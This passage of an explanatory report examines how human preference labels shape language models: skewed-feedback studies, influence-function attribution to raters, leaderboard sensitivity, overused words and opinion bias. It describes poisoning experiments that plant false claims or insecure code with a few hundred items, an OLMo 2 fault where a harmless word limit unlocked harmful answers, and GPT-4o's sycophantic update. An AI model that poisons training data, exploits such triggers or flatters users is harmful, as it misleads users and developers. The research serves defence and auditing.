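In the last row, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% gives a rough idea of how much chance contributed for this model.

The surveys supplied both the training preferences and the measure of political direction, so the study tests whether preferences carry over to new questions from the same source. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models on PRISM raters from individual countries, then compares the models' scores with a separate source, answers to international opinion surveys.

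Developers who train on their users' feedback may not fully control who their raters are. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models that each learned from their own users. Small initial differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Nobody has yet shown that this happens with commercial models.

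### Small amounts of skewed feedback

Other experiments deliberately skew part of the feedback towards one result and measure how far the model moves. These studies test real models, whereas the theorems about strategic raters describe the worst mathematically possible cases. The experiments give a rough upper bound on how far the same amount of honest feedback might move a model, since honest raters judge many subjects and don't all push in one direction.

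*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested models with about 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 feedback items favoured a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose that claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the experiment. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

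The effect mostly disappeared when the model answered in its own words. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, up to 40% of them skewed, the model gave the same kind of answer as before training. But when 5,000 of 10,000 items were skewed, the false claim appeared in 16% of free-text answers. A multiple-choice test can therefore detect a shift in preference that an ordinary user would rarely see.

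Free-text answers changed more when the feedback favoured an insecure coding habit. When 200 of the 2,000 items were skewed, the habit appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than it can replace what the model knows. If so, a rater's taste for warm answers would be easier to pass on than a mistaken belief, since most models can already write warmly.

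The training method made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. With DPO and the same amount of skewed feedback, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free text. The 11% is far below 51%, whether it is the final rate or the increase, although they call the effects comparable.

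### Number or share

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of skewed items mattered more than their share of the data. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, the untrained model chose the false claim 34% of the time. Training with 200 skewed items among 2,000 (10%) raised the rate to 80.7%, an increase of 47 percentage points. With 100 among roughly 10,000 ordinary items (about 1%), the rate was 73%, an increase of 39 points. They also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious training examples mattered more than their proportion.

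A likely reason is that the ordinary feedback concerned other subjects, so almost all the feedback on the particular financial claim was still skewed, however large the dataset became. Ten thousand judgements about recipes and emails do little to cancel 100 judgements that all favour that claim. Törnberg and colleagues instead diluted their feedback with other people's answers to the same questions, and the effect shrank greatly. Both results fit the idea that a rater's influence depends much more on their share of the labels on a particular subject than on their share of the whole dataset.

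*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, tested 22 open models with DPO. The researchers skewed 3% of Anthropic's public comparisons, or about 5,000 pairs, towards mentioning a target, which was a particular company or political topic. They measured how much more often each model mentioned that target under a specific test condition. Averaged over four such targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Outside the test condition, most models behaved almost normally.

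Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 78 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. DPO's small effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that DPO is generally resistant. The two studies differed in their models, their targets and how much of the training data the researchers controlled.

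Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew log-linearly with the share of skewed pairs. But in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number of skewed pairs, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts Hillel and colleagues' finding about numbers. Testing that finding would require adding ordinary pairs while keeping the number of skewed pairs fixed.

Skewed feedback can also affect a separate reward model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained partly on skewed pairs scored the planted kind of answer higher than the one raters had originally chosen, though the training data contained no direct comparisons of the two.

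### From experiments to commercial training

These results don't carry over directly to a commercial model. A developer may filter its feedback, use only part of it or give some sources more weight. If it trains on 1% of its user ratings, about two of every 200 skewed ratings would reach the training data. If it gives extra weight to rare subjects, those two could count for more. Outsiders don't know the filters or the weights, so they can't tell how many real ratings an experiment's 200 items correspond to.

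Raters in a commercial pool are also likely to give opposing labels on any common subject, but this protection is weaker on obscure subjects, where a developer may have only a few ratings.

A result from one model is also a poor guide to other models. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the same procedure had almost no effect on one open model and a near-total effect on another. Commercial models go through further stages of training, which could weaken a change or preserve it. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and Törnberg and colleagues say their study tests a mechanism and doesn't estimate the size of its effect in deployed systems.

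An honest rater's labels differ mainly in being spread more widely. If the InstructGPT contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied well over 200 labels, but on many subjects that other contractors also judged.

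## Tracing a model's behaviour back to particular labels

The experiments with skewed feedback measure how a given set of labels changes a model. A developer who notices that a finished model is too warm has to work backwards from the behaviour to the labels that caused it. The most direct way is to retrain the model without the suspected labels.

### Retraining without one rater

For a pool of 40 raters, leave-one-rater-out retraining takes at least 41 training runs, one with all the labels and one without each rater's. In practice it takes many more, because results also vary by chance. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) repeatedly retrained OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on altered sets of preference pairs. The original model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of their test requests. When they removed between 3,000 and 30,000 random pairs,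 the rate ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%. If chance typically moves the rate by 0.8 points, detecting a rater who changes it by 0.5 points takes about 20 runs with that rater's labels and 20 without. Testing all 40 raters this way would take about 820 runs.

OpenAI retrained InstructGPT's reward model several times, leaving out a different fifth of the raters each time. It reported how well each model predicted the choices of the raters it left out, but not how their labels would have changed that model's scores.

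### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function replaces the new training run with a calculation on the finished model. The earlier formula for how far one label shifts the warmth weight, (outcome − p)x / total information, is an influence function for a one-parameter model. The general version follows from the same balance condition.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of label i's loss, meaning the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training ends where the gradients of all n labels cancel:

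g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = 0

Now let label i count slightly less, with a weight of 1 − t instead of 1. The sum becomes −t gᵢ, so the parameters have to move until it is zero again. The distance depends on the curvature of the training loss, H, a matrix that gives the change in the summed gradient for a small move in the parameters. A move of Δθ adds HΔθ to the sum, so

HΔθ = t gᵢ, which gives Δθ = t H⁻¹gᵢ

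Setting t = 1 extrapolates from a slight reduction to complete removal. If f is the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a warm answer, and ∇f is its gradient, then

change in f from removing label i ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ

A label has a large effect on a behaviour if it strongly influences parameters that the other labels constrain only weakly and the behaviour depends on those parameters. In the earlier example with 139 selected labels, removing one click for the blunt answer raises the warmth weight by 0.05. For a new pair whose answers differ by 1 on warmth, the predicted chance that a rater picks the warmer answer then rises from 80.0% to 80.8%.

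The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training reached the bottom, neither of which is strictly true of a large network. The curvature matrix, H, is also too big to compute. Min and colleagues, who applied influence functions to reward models, adjusted 42 million parameters, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours, and calculating every label's influence then took 92 seconds. They couldn't check the estimates against exact values, which aren't feasible to calculate for a model of that size.

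### Adding up one rater's labels

These estimates are additive, so a rater's estimated influence is the sum of ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ over all her labels. A developer that has an estimate for each label can total them by rater, vendor or week with almost no extra computation.

Summing the influences of a rater's labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing them if they all push the model the same way. Suppose 100 labels bear on whether to answer anxious users warmly. One rater supplied 80 and always chose the warm answer, while the other raters split their 20 evenly. The fitted model predicts that a rater will choose the warm answer 90% of the time. Retraining without those 80 labels would lower this to 50%, but the summed influences predict a fall only to 79%.

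The estimate is too small because H includes the curvature from the rater's own labels, which is four-fifths of the total for this parameter and would disappear if her labels were removed. The sum therefore understates a rater's influence most on subjects where she gave the largest share of the labels.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies a correction that recalculates the curvature without the group's labels. The correction overshoots in this extreme example, predicting 10%, but the paper found it surprisingly accurate on real data. It requires a new calculation for every group, which takes a lot of compute.

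Koh and colleagues also tested the plain sum. In each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained a simple classifier without each group in turn. The sums usually understated the true effects but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. A developer could therefore use the sums to find the few raters who seem to matter most, and test only those by retraining without them. But Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the ranking fails, and their classifiers had a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have.

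Koh and colleagues found no correlation between a crowdworker's influence and the number of examples they supplied to a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. This supports the theoretical point that a rater's share of the labels is a poor predictor of their effect.

Ranking labels individually can also miss the group of labels with the largest combined effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes "amplification", in which removing several examples together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if two raters supply nearly all the labels in favour of jokes, removing one rater's labels may change little because the other's remain. The paper also describes "cancellation", in which removing another example undoes part of the effect of removing the others.

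### Finding biased labels in a reward model

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find labels that reflect a known bias. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer or, in a separate dataset, 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each dataset, then calculated how each label affected the model's loss on a validation set of pairs without that bias. They treated labels that raised the loss as suspect. The validation set for length held 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and the one for sycophancy held 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective.

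They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Methods that looked for unusual pairs, or for pairs on which the reward model's prediction was uncertain, scored about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions' detection rate was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length and 14.8% higher for sycophancy.

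A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still raises many false alarms when biased labels are rare. It might, for example, catch 70% of the reversed labels while flagging 25% of the others. Here it would flag about 690 reversed labels and 3,500 others, so only one in six flagged labels would be reversed.

The method also worked on Anthropic's original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that most increased the loss on the concise validation set and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. They judged another 38 correct and called the remaining 15 ties, so a developer who deleted all 100 would have discarded many sound judgements.

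Whether a label counts as harmful depends on the validation set. If the validation pairs reward brevity, the method flags raters who favour length, whether they were careless or wanted more detail. Fifty validation pairs were enough for good detection, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. A few people choosing the validation pairs could therefore decide whose labels look suspect across a much larger pool of raters.

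In another test, Min and colleagues tried to steer a simulated non-expert rater, "Bob", towards a simulated expert, "Alice". Both chose between answers using real people's scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted those scores differently. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob labelled 8,218. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used influence functions to find which labels helped or hurt its predictions of Alice's choices. A simple classifier then used the difference between the helpful and harmful labels to set new weights for Bob.

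Across five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. The simulation assumes that both raters give every answer the same four scores and differ only in how they weight those scores. Real novices might misjudge correctness itself, and a person can't adopt new numerical weights on request.

These results concern reward models, so they don't show how long a chatbot's replies would be after reinforcement learning. To measure a rater's influence on the chatbot, the researchers would have had to train a separate chatbot with each version of the reward model.

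### Checking the suspects by retraining

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that many tests use planted examples because nobody knows which examples in a real dataset caused a behaviour, which leaves no correct answer to score a method against. Xiao and Aranguri instead tested the examples they suspected by removing them and retraining the language model.

They investigated a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. The model refused harmful requests but answered some of them when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The fault appeared during DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them, so the labels came from an AI judge rather than from people.

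To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They did the same for harmful and harmless replies to 150 prompts that triggered the fault, and averaged the results. They most suspected the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to this average. Many of these pairs answered harmful requests, and GPT-4o had chosen the answer that complied over the one that refused.

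The table compares this method with two others. One measures the similarity of gradients, which is related to influence functions but takes less compute. The other uses an AI judge to rate how toxic each answer is. Without any removal, 7.6% of answers were harmful.

| How the suspects were ranked | Harmful answers after removing 3,000 pairs | After removing 30,000 pairs | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
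| At random | 6.8% | 6.7% | None |
| Similar activations | 5.1% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Similar gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Toxicity, by AI judge | 3.5% | 3.6% | $500 |

The gradient method found a small group of harmful pairs quickly but did worse when it had to find a large one. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients measure sensitivity too locally to rank pairs that differ a lot from the test prompts. The rate varied enough after random removals that the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

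Reversing the 30,000 labels with the most similar activations worked better than removing them and lowered the rate to 1.7%. It also reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, but so did reversing 30,000 random labels.

The researchers also removed all the pairs from the four source models that supplied the most suspect pairs. This lowered the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the method used to identify the four models. A developer could do the same with human raters by ranking the labels, finding the raters who supplied an unusual number of suspect labels, and retraining without those raters' labels.

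### Votes that change a ranking

Retraining is easy when the model is very small, like those that produce public rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two language models' answers to their own prompts and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into one score for each language model.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. They used influence estimates to pick the votes, then did an exact refit of the scores without them. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such an upset has a large influence because the fitted scores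 make it so unlikely.

Changing the leader took more votes in other rankings. Huang and colleagues had to remove 28 of 29,845 votes from an arena for models that read images, 61 of 24,469 from one for web search, and 92 of 3,355 from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. They suggest that the questions and experts made MT-bench more robust. MT-bench also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change. The search for votes to remove is approximate, so it can miss smaller sets that would change the leader.

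These are worst cases, because the method searches for the most damaging of the roughly 1.65 billion ways to remove two of the 57,477 votes. The result shows that the two leading models were almost tied, so the votes gave little reason to put either first.

A ranking exaggerates small changes because it reports only the order. Two scores can swap places after a tiny change, even though the predicted outcome of any comparison barely moves. A trained language model gives probabilities over answers, and removing two labels would normally shift those only slightly. It also has billions of parameters shared across prompts, so nobody can work out the effect of a removal by refitting a few dozen scores. Still, if a developer released whichever model ranked first, a tiny change in the votes could change which model it released.

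### Describing what the labels reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing in words what influential labels have in common, which a list of them doesn't explain. The method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "refuses user's request". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

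Only the regression uses the labels, so a developer can run the earlier steps before paying raters, to check whether the answers differ in the ways it wants to ask about.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that raters' preferences were often opposite across them. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was unsafe. In Anthropic's comparisons, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train a model on conflicting labels.

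The descriptions can mislead a developer who takes them as the raters' opinions. In Community Alignment, the public dataset from raters in five countries, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to score answers about sustainability lower on all prompts, including those where it is relevant.

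The features recovered about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, so they leave out much of what raters respond to. They are also only correlated with raters' choices, so raters may have chosen an answer for some other quality that tends to accompany the feature. To test whether the refusal labels affected training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed.

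*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) prompts language models to summarise preference data as written principles. When Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, theirs found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, which the older method missed.

Because the Community Alignment dataset records who supplied each label, Movva and colleagues could also estimate how individual raters differed. Raters differed most over format. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This kind of analysis can show that a rater who supplied many labels has unusual preferences, but not how much those preferences affected a model.

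None of this shows why a rater chose a particular answer. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that infers the reasons for people's choices and lets them correct it. A language model lists possible reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The system then uses a person's choices to infer their preferences along those dimensions, and shows these in plain language for the person to confirm, remove or change. A rater who chose a warm reply for its practical advice could remove the inference that she likes warmth.

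The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people confirm or remove inferences improved predictions by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films. People still preferred the film summaries that included their edits, so a rater's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

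For language model answers, the method's 15 dimensions, which included conciseness and emotional resonance, captured only 6% of the variation between the answers' embeddings, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test this version of the method with people.

### What an outside auditor would need

To trace a released model's warmth to particular raters, an outside auditor would need an identifier for the rater behind each label. A random code would be enough, as long as each rater kept the same code for all their work.

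The auditor would also need the selection record, which lists the pairs the developer considered, the ones it sent to each rater and the probability of selecting each. Without it, the auditor could mistake the effect of unusual prompts for a rater's unusual tastes. A rater's early labels may also have affected which pairs a selection rule chose later. Leave-one-rater-out retraining removes her labels but keeps those later pairs, so it would miss this part of her influence. Measuring it would require repeating the collection with new labels.

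The auditor would also need to know how much each label counted in training after the developer filtered some labels and repeated others. To calculate gradients or retrain, the auditor would need the model's parameters from before and after preference training. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a fast search for influential groups of data. It warns that someone could use such information to steer a model, but favours openness because the sensitivity exists whether or not anyone measures it.

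No public release described here includes everything on this list for a model trained on human labels. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo is the only recent, competitive family of open models with the data and intermediate checkpoints needed for retraining, but OLMo 2's preference labels came from GPT-4o. Community Alignment identifies its raters by code, but an auditor who trained a model on it would learn about that model, not about a commercial one.

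## Signs of the rater pool in released models

Outsiders who can't see the labels or selection records can study what a released model writes. If it uses particular words or expresses particular opinions unusually often, its raters may have favoured them. But pretraining text, example answers, written instructions and AI judges can all produce the same patterns, so researchers need comparisons that separate these causes.

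### Overused words

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" became much more common in scientific papers. To list these words, Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared how often each word appeared in 2020 and 2024 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They worked down from the largest increases, skipping words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50.

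Next, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.2 to 14 uses per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned these words simply by imitating its pretraining text. OpenAI hasn't published that text, so Juzek and Ward checked the kinds of writing it probably included. They found that "delves" appeared fewer than four times per million words in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia.

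They also measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to Llama 2 before and after Meta's fine-tuning and RLHF. Lower scores mean more predictable text. Human abstracts scored 1.62 and ChatGPT's scored 1.63 with the original version, compared with 1.05 and 0.89 with the later version. Meta's training therefore made Llama better at predicting ChatGPT's style than human style, but the difference could come from features other than the 21 words.

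*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared word use in two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. The Base version had only pretraining, while the Instruct version also had instruction tuning, safety training and preference training. Both versions wrote continuations of 9,853 abstracts after being given the first half of each. Instruct used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models, Instruct used 28 significantly more often than Base did.

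Some of the largest increases are unreliable. Base used "nuanced" only about once in the whole sample, and "radar" rose about 27-fold, apparently because a few of the source abstracts were about radar. But the overlap with the earlier lists is much harder to explain by chance.

Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, since nothing is known to link the other training stages to these words. Counting the words after each stage would test this directly, and they suggest OLMo as a good model for such work. OLMo 2's preference labels came from GPT-4o, so a sharp rise after preference training would show that an AI judge can spread the words without any new human ratings.

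### Do raters prefer these words?

In the 2024 study, 201 people in India chose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without words from the list. They showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may also have made some abstracts worse.

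The 2025 study avoided that problem by having Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words Instruct favoured and one with few. They excluded versions containing any of the original 21 words, so this experiment didn't test "delve" itself. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, mostly from Africa, and excluded nearly half, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

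That result is statistically significant if every choice is independent, but about 213 people made roughly 19 choices each. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person, but they tested whether the preference differed from zero, not from 50%. The standard error implied by their figures is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be chance.

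Even if the preference is real, it seems too weak to explain the change in Llama's vocabulary. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With the drift penalty β set to 0.1, if both versions were equally likely before, the optimal model would produce the preferred one about 2.6 times as often as the other. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. When the version with more of the favoured words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time.

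The two studies therefore support the claim that later training, probably including feedback training, favours these words, but they give much weaker evidence that raters like the words.

### The regional English explanation

A popular explanation is that "delve" is more common in the English of countries where AI companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. For the 2024 study, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no variety in which the listed words were especially common. But most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus. "Delve" appears only once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and news, so a sample that size could easily miss a real difference.

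The 2025 experiment can't settle the matter either, because it had no participants from the Global North. Americans might have made the same choices, in which case the raters' region would not explain them. The little that OpenAI has published about its contractors doesn't point to Nigeria, since most of those who answered its InstructGPT survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American.

Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters who don't have time to judge the content may also treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality.

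Researchers could test these explanations by showing the same pairs of abstracts to younger and older people in Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States, and giving half of each group a short time limit. If only Nigerians preferred the words, that would support the regional explanation. If hurried people in every country preferred them, the rating task would be a better explanation.

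The words a model overuses can also change quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Raters may have turned against "delve", or OpenAI may have discouraged it. A stable regional dialect can't easily explain both changes.

### A word habit traced to its source

OpenAI used its internal records to trace one such habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. An answer in that style therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other answers.

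The Nerdy setting came with a written instruction to be playful, which partly explained the habit. OpenAI also suspected the training rewards, so it compared the scores of answers to the same task that did and didn't mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward signal designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with the creatures higher.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which could strengthen the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data.

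In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings contributed to that reward signal. The immediate cause of the goblins was a reward for one optional personality, but an outsider who noticed them might have blamed raters who liked fantasy. The comparison that revealed the cause required the rewards for individual answers, which companies rarely publish.

### Matching models to opinion polls

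*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now obsolete. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

Their measure takes the order of the options into account, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". It finds the smallest total distance that the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Then

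match = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. If a model always chooses the first, the distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the match is 0.67 rather than 1, even though the model always gives the group's most popular answer.

The models without feedback training best matched people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model without feedback training, with the later text-davinci-003.

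| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, matched every group in the table less well, and liberals became the best match because their score fell least. The scores fell partly because the model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, which lowers its match with any group whose members disagree. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common views among liberals and moderates. A small β could produce this pattern by turning a majority's preference into a near-certain answer, but the pattern doesn't show whose preference it was.

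Santurkar and colleagues noted that the later models best matched groups resembling InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and educated. They warned that this doesn't show who rated OpenAI's commercial models, because the company hadn't published that information. The polls are also a poor way to identify those raters, because every group in them was American, unlike most of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey.

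Other results also make a simple link to raters less likely. All nine models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, including those without feedback training, so a shortage of older raters can't be the only cause. AI21's feedback-trained model matched much the same groups as the models without feedback training. OpenAI's instructions, its choice of prompts or its raters could explain why its models changed more than AI21's. The researchers had to classify the models from incomplete public descriptions, so the two OpenAI models may differ in more than feedback training.

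The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion in 52 of 62 cases and answered directly in five, while GPT-3.5 declined in 33. The essay also notes that ChatGPT didn't use text-davinci-003, so findings about that model may not apply to what ChatGPT's users saw.

Newer models can match people's answers more closely. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average match with opinions across countries, at 0.862, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was among the lowest. Every model's match varied widely between countries. The study suggests that weaker coverage of less common languages may partly explain the older models' low scores. Because finished models differ in more than the feedback they were trained on, these results neither confirm nor refute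 the shift that Santurkar and colleagues found.

### Surveying reward models

Reward models reflect the raters' labels more directly than finished chatbots do, and they can score every survey answer without declining. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on survey answers and turned their scores into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, unlike the OpenAI models in the 2023 study. Ranking groups by how well they matched gave a fairly similar order for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models.

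This similarity could come from shared patterns in pretraining text or preference data, but the conversion of scores to probabilities may also contribute. If a reward model scores four options 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 61%. If the scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the order is the same but the first gets only 28%. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will tend to match groups whose members spread their answers evenly, regardless of what its raters thought.

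Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the pretraining explanation more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends".

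Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the Llama-based one to forms of "freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any instruction tuning. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and persisted.

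Two reward models can therefore have different values even if the same people supplied their labels. Raters could still have influence, because a set of labels could move both models in the same direction and leave the gap between them. One-word answers also can't show how much the difference affects a long reply.

Attributing an opinion to raters requires a set of training runs that change one thing at a time.

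| Possible source of the opinion | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model | Answer pairs and labels |
| Raters' own views | The rater pool | Base model, answer pairs and instructions |
| Written instructions | The raters' guidelines | Base model, raters and answer pairs |
| Choice of prompts | The prompts that raters see | Base model, raters and instructions |
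| AI judge | Use human labels instead | Base model, answer pairs and instructions |

Researchers would need to survey the models before and after preference training, and to check whether opinions in multiple-choice tests appear in ordinary conversation.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The shift was obvious, and it coincided with a change in the feedback OpenAI used.

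OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

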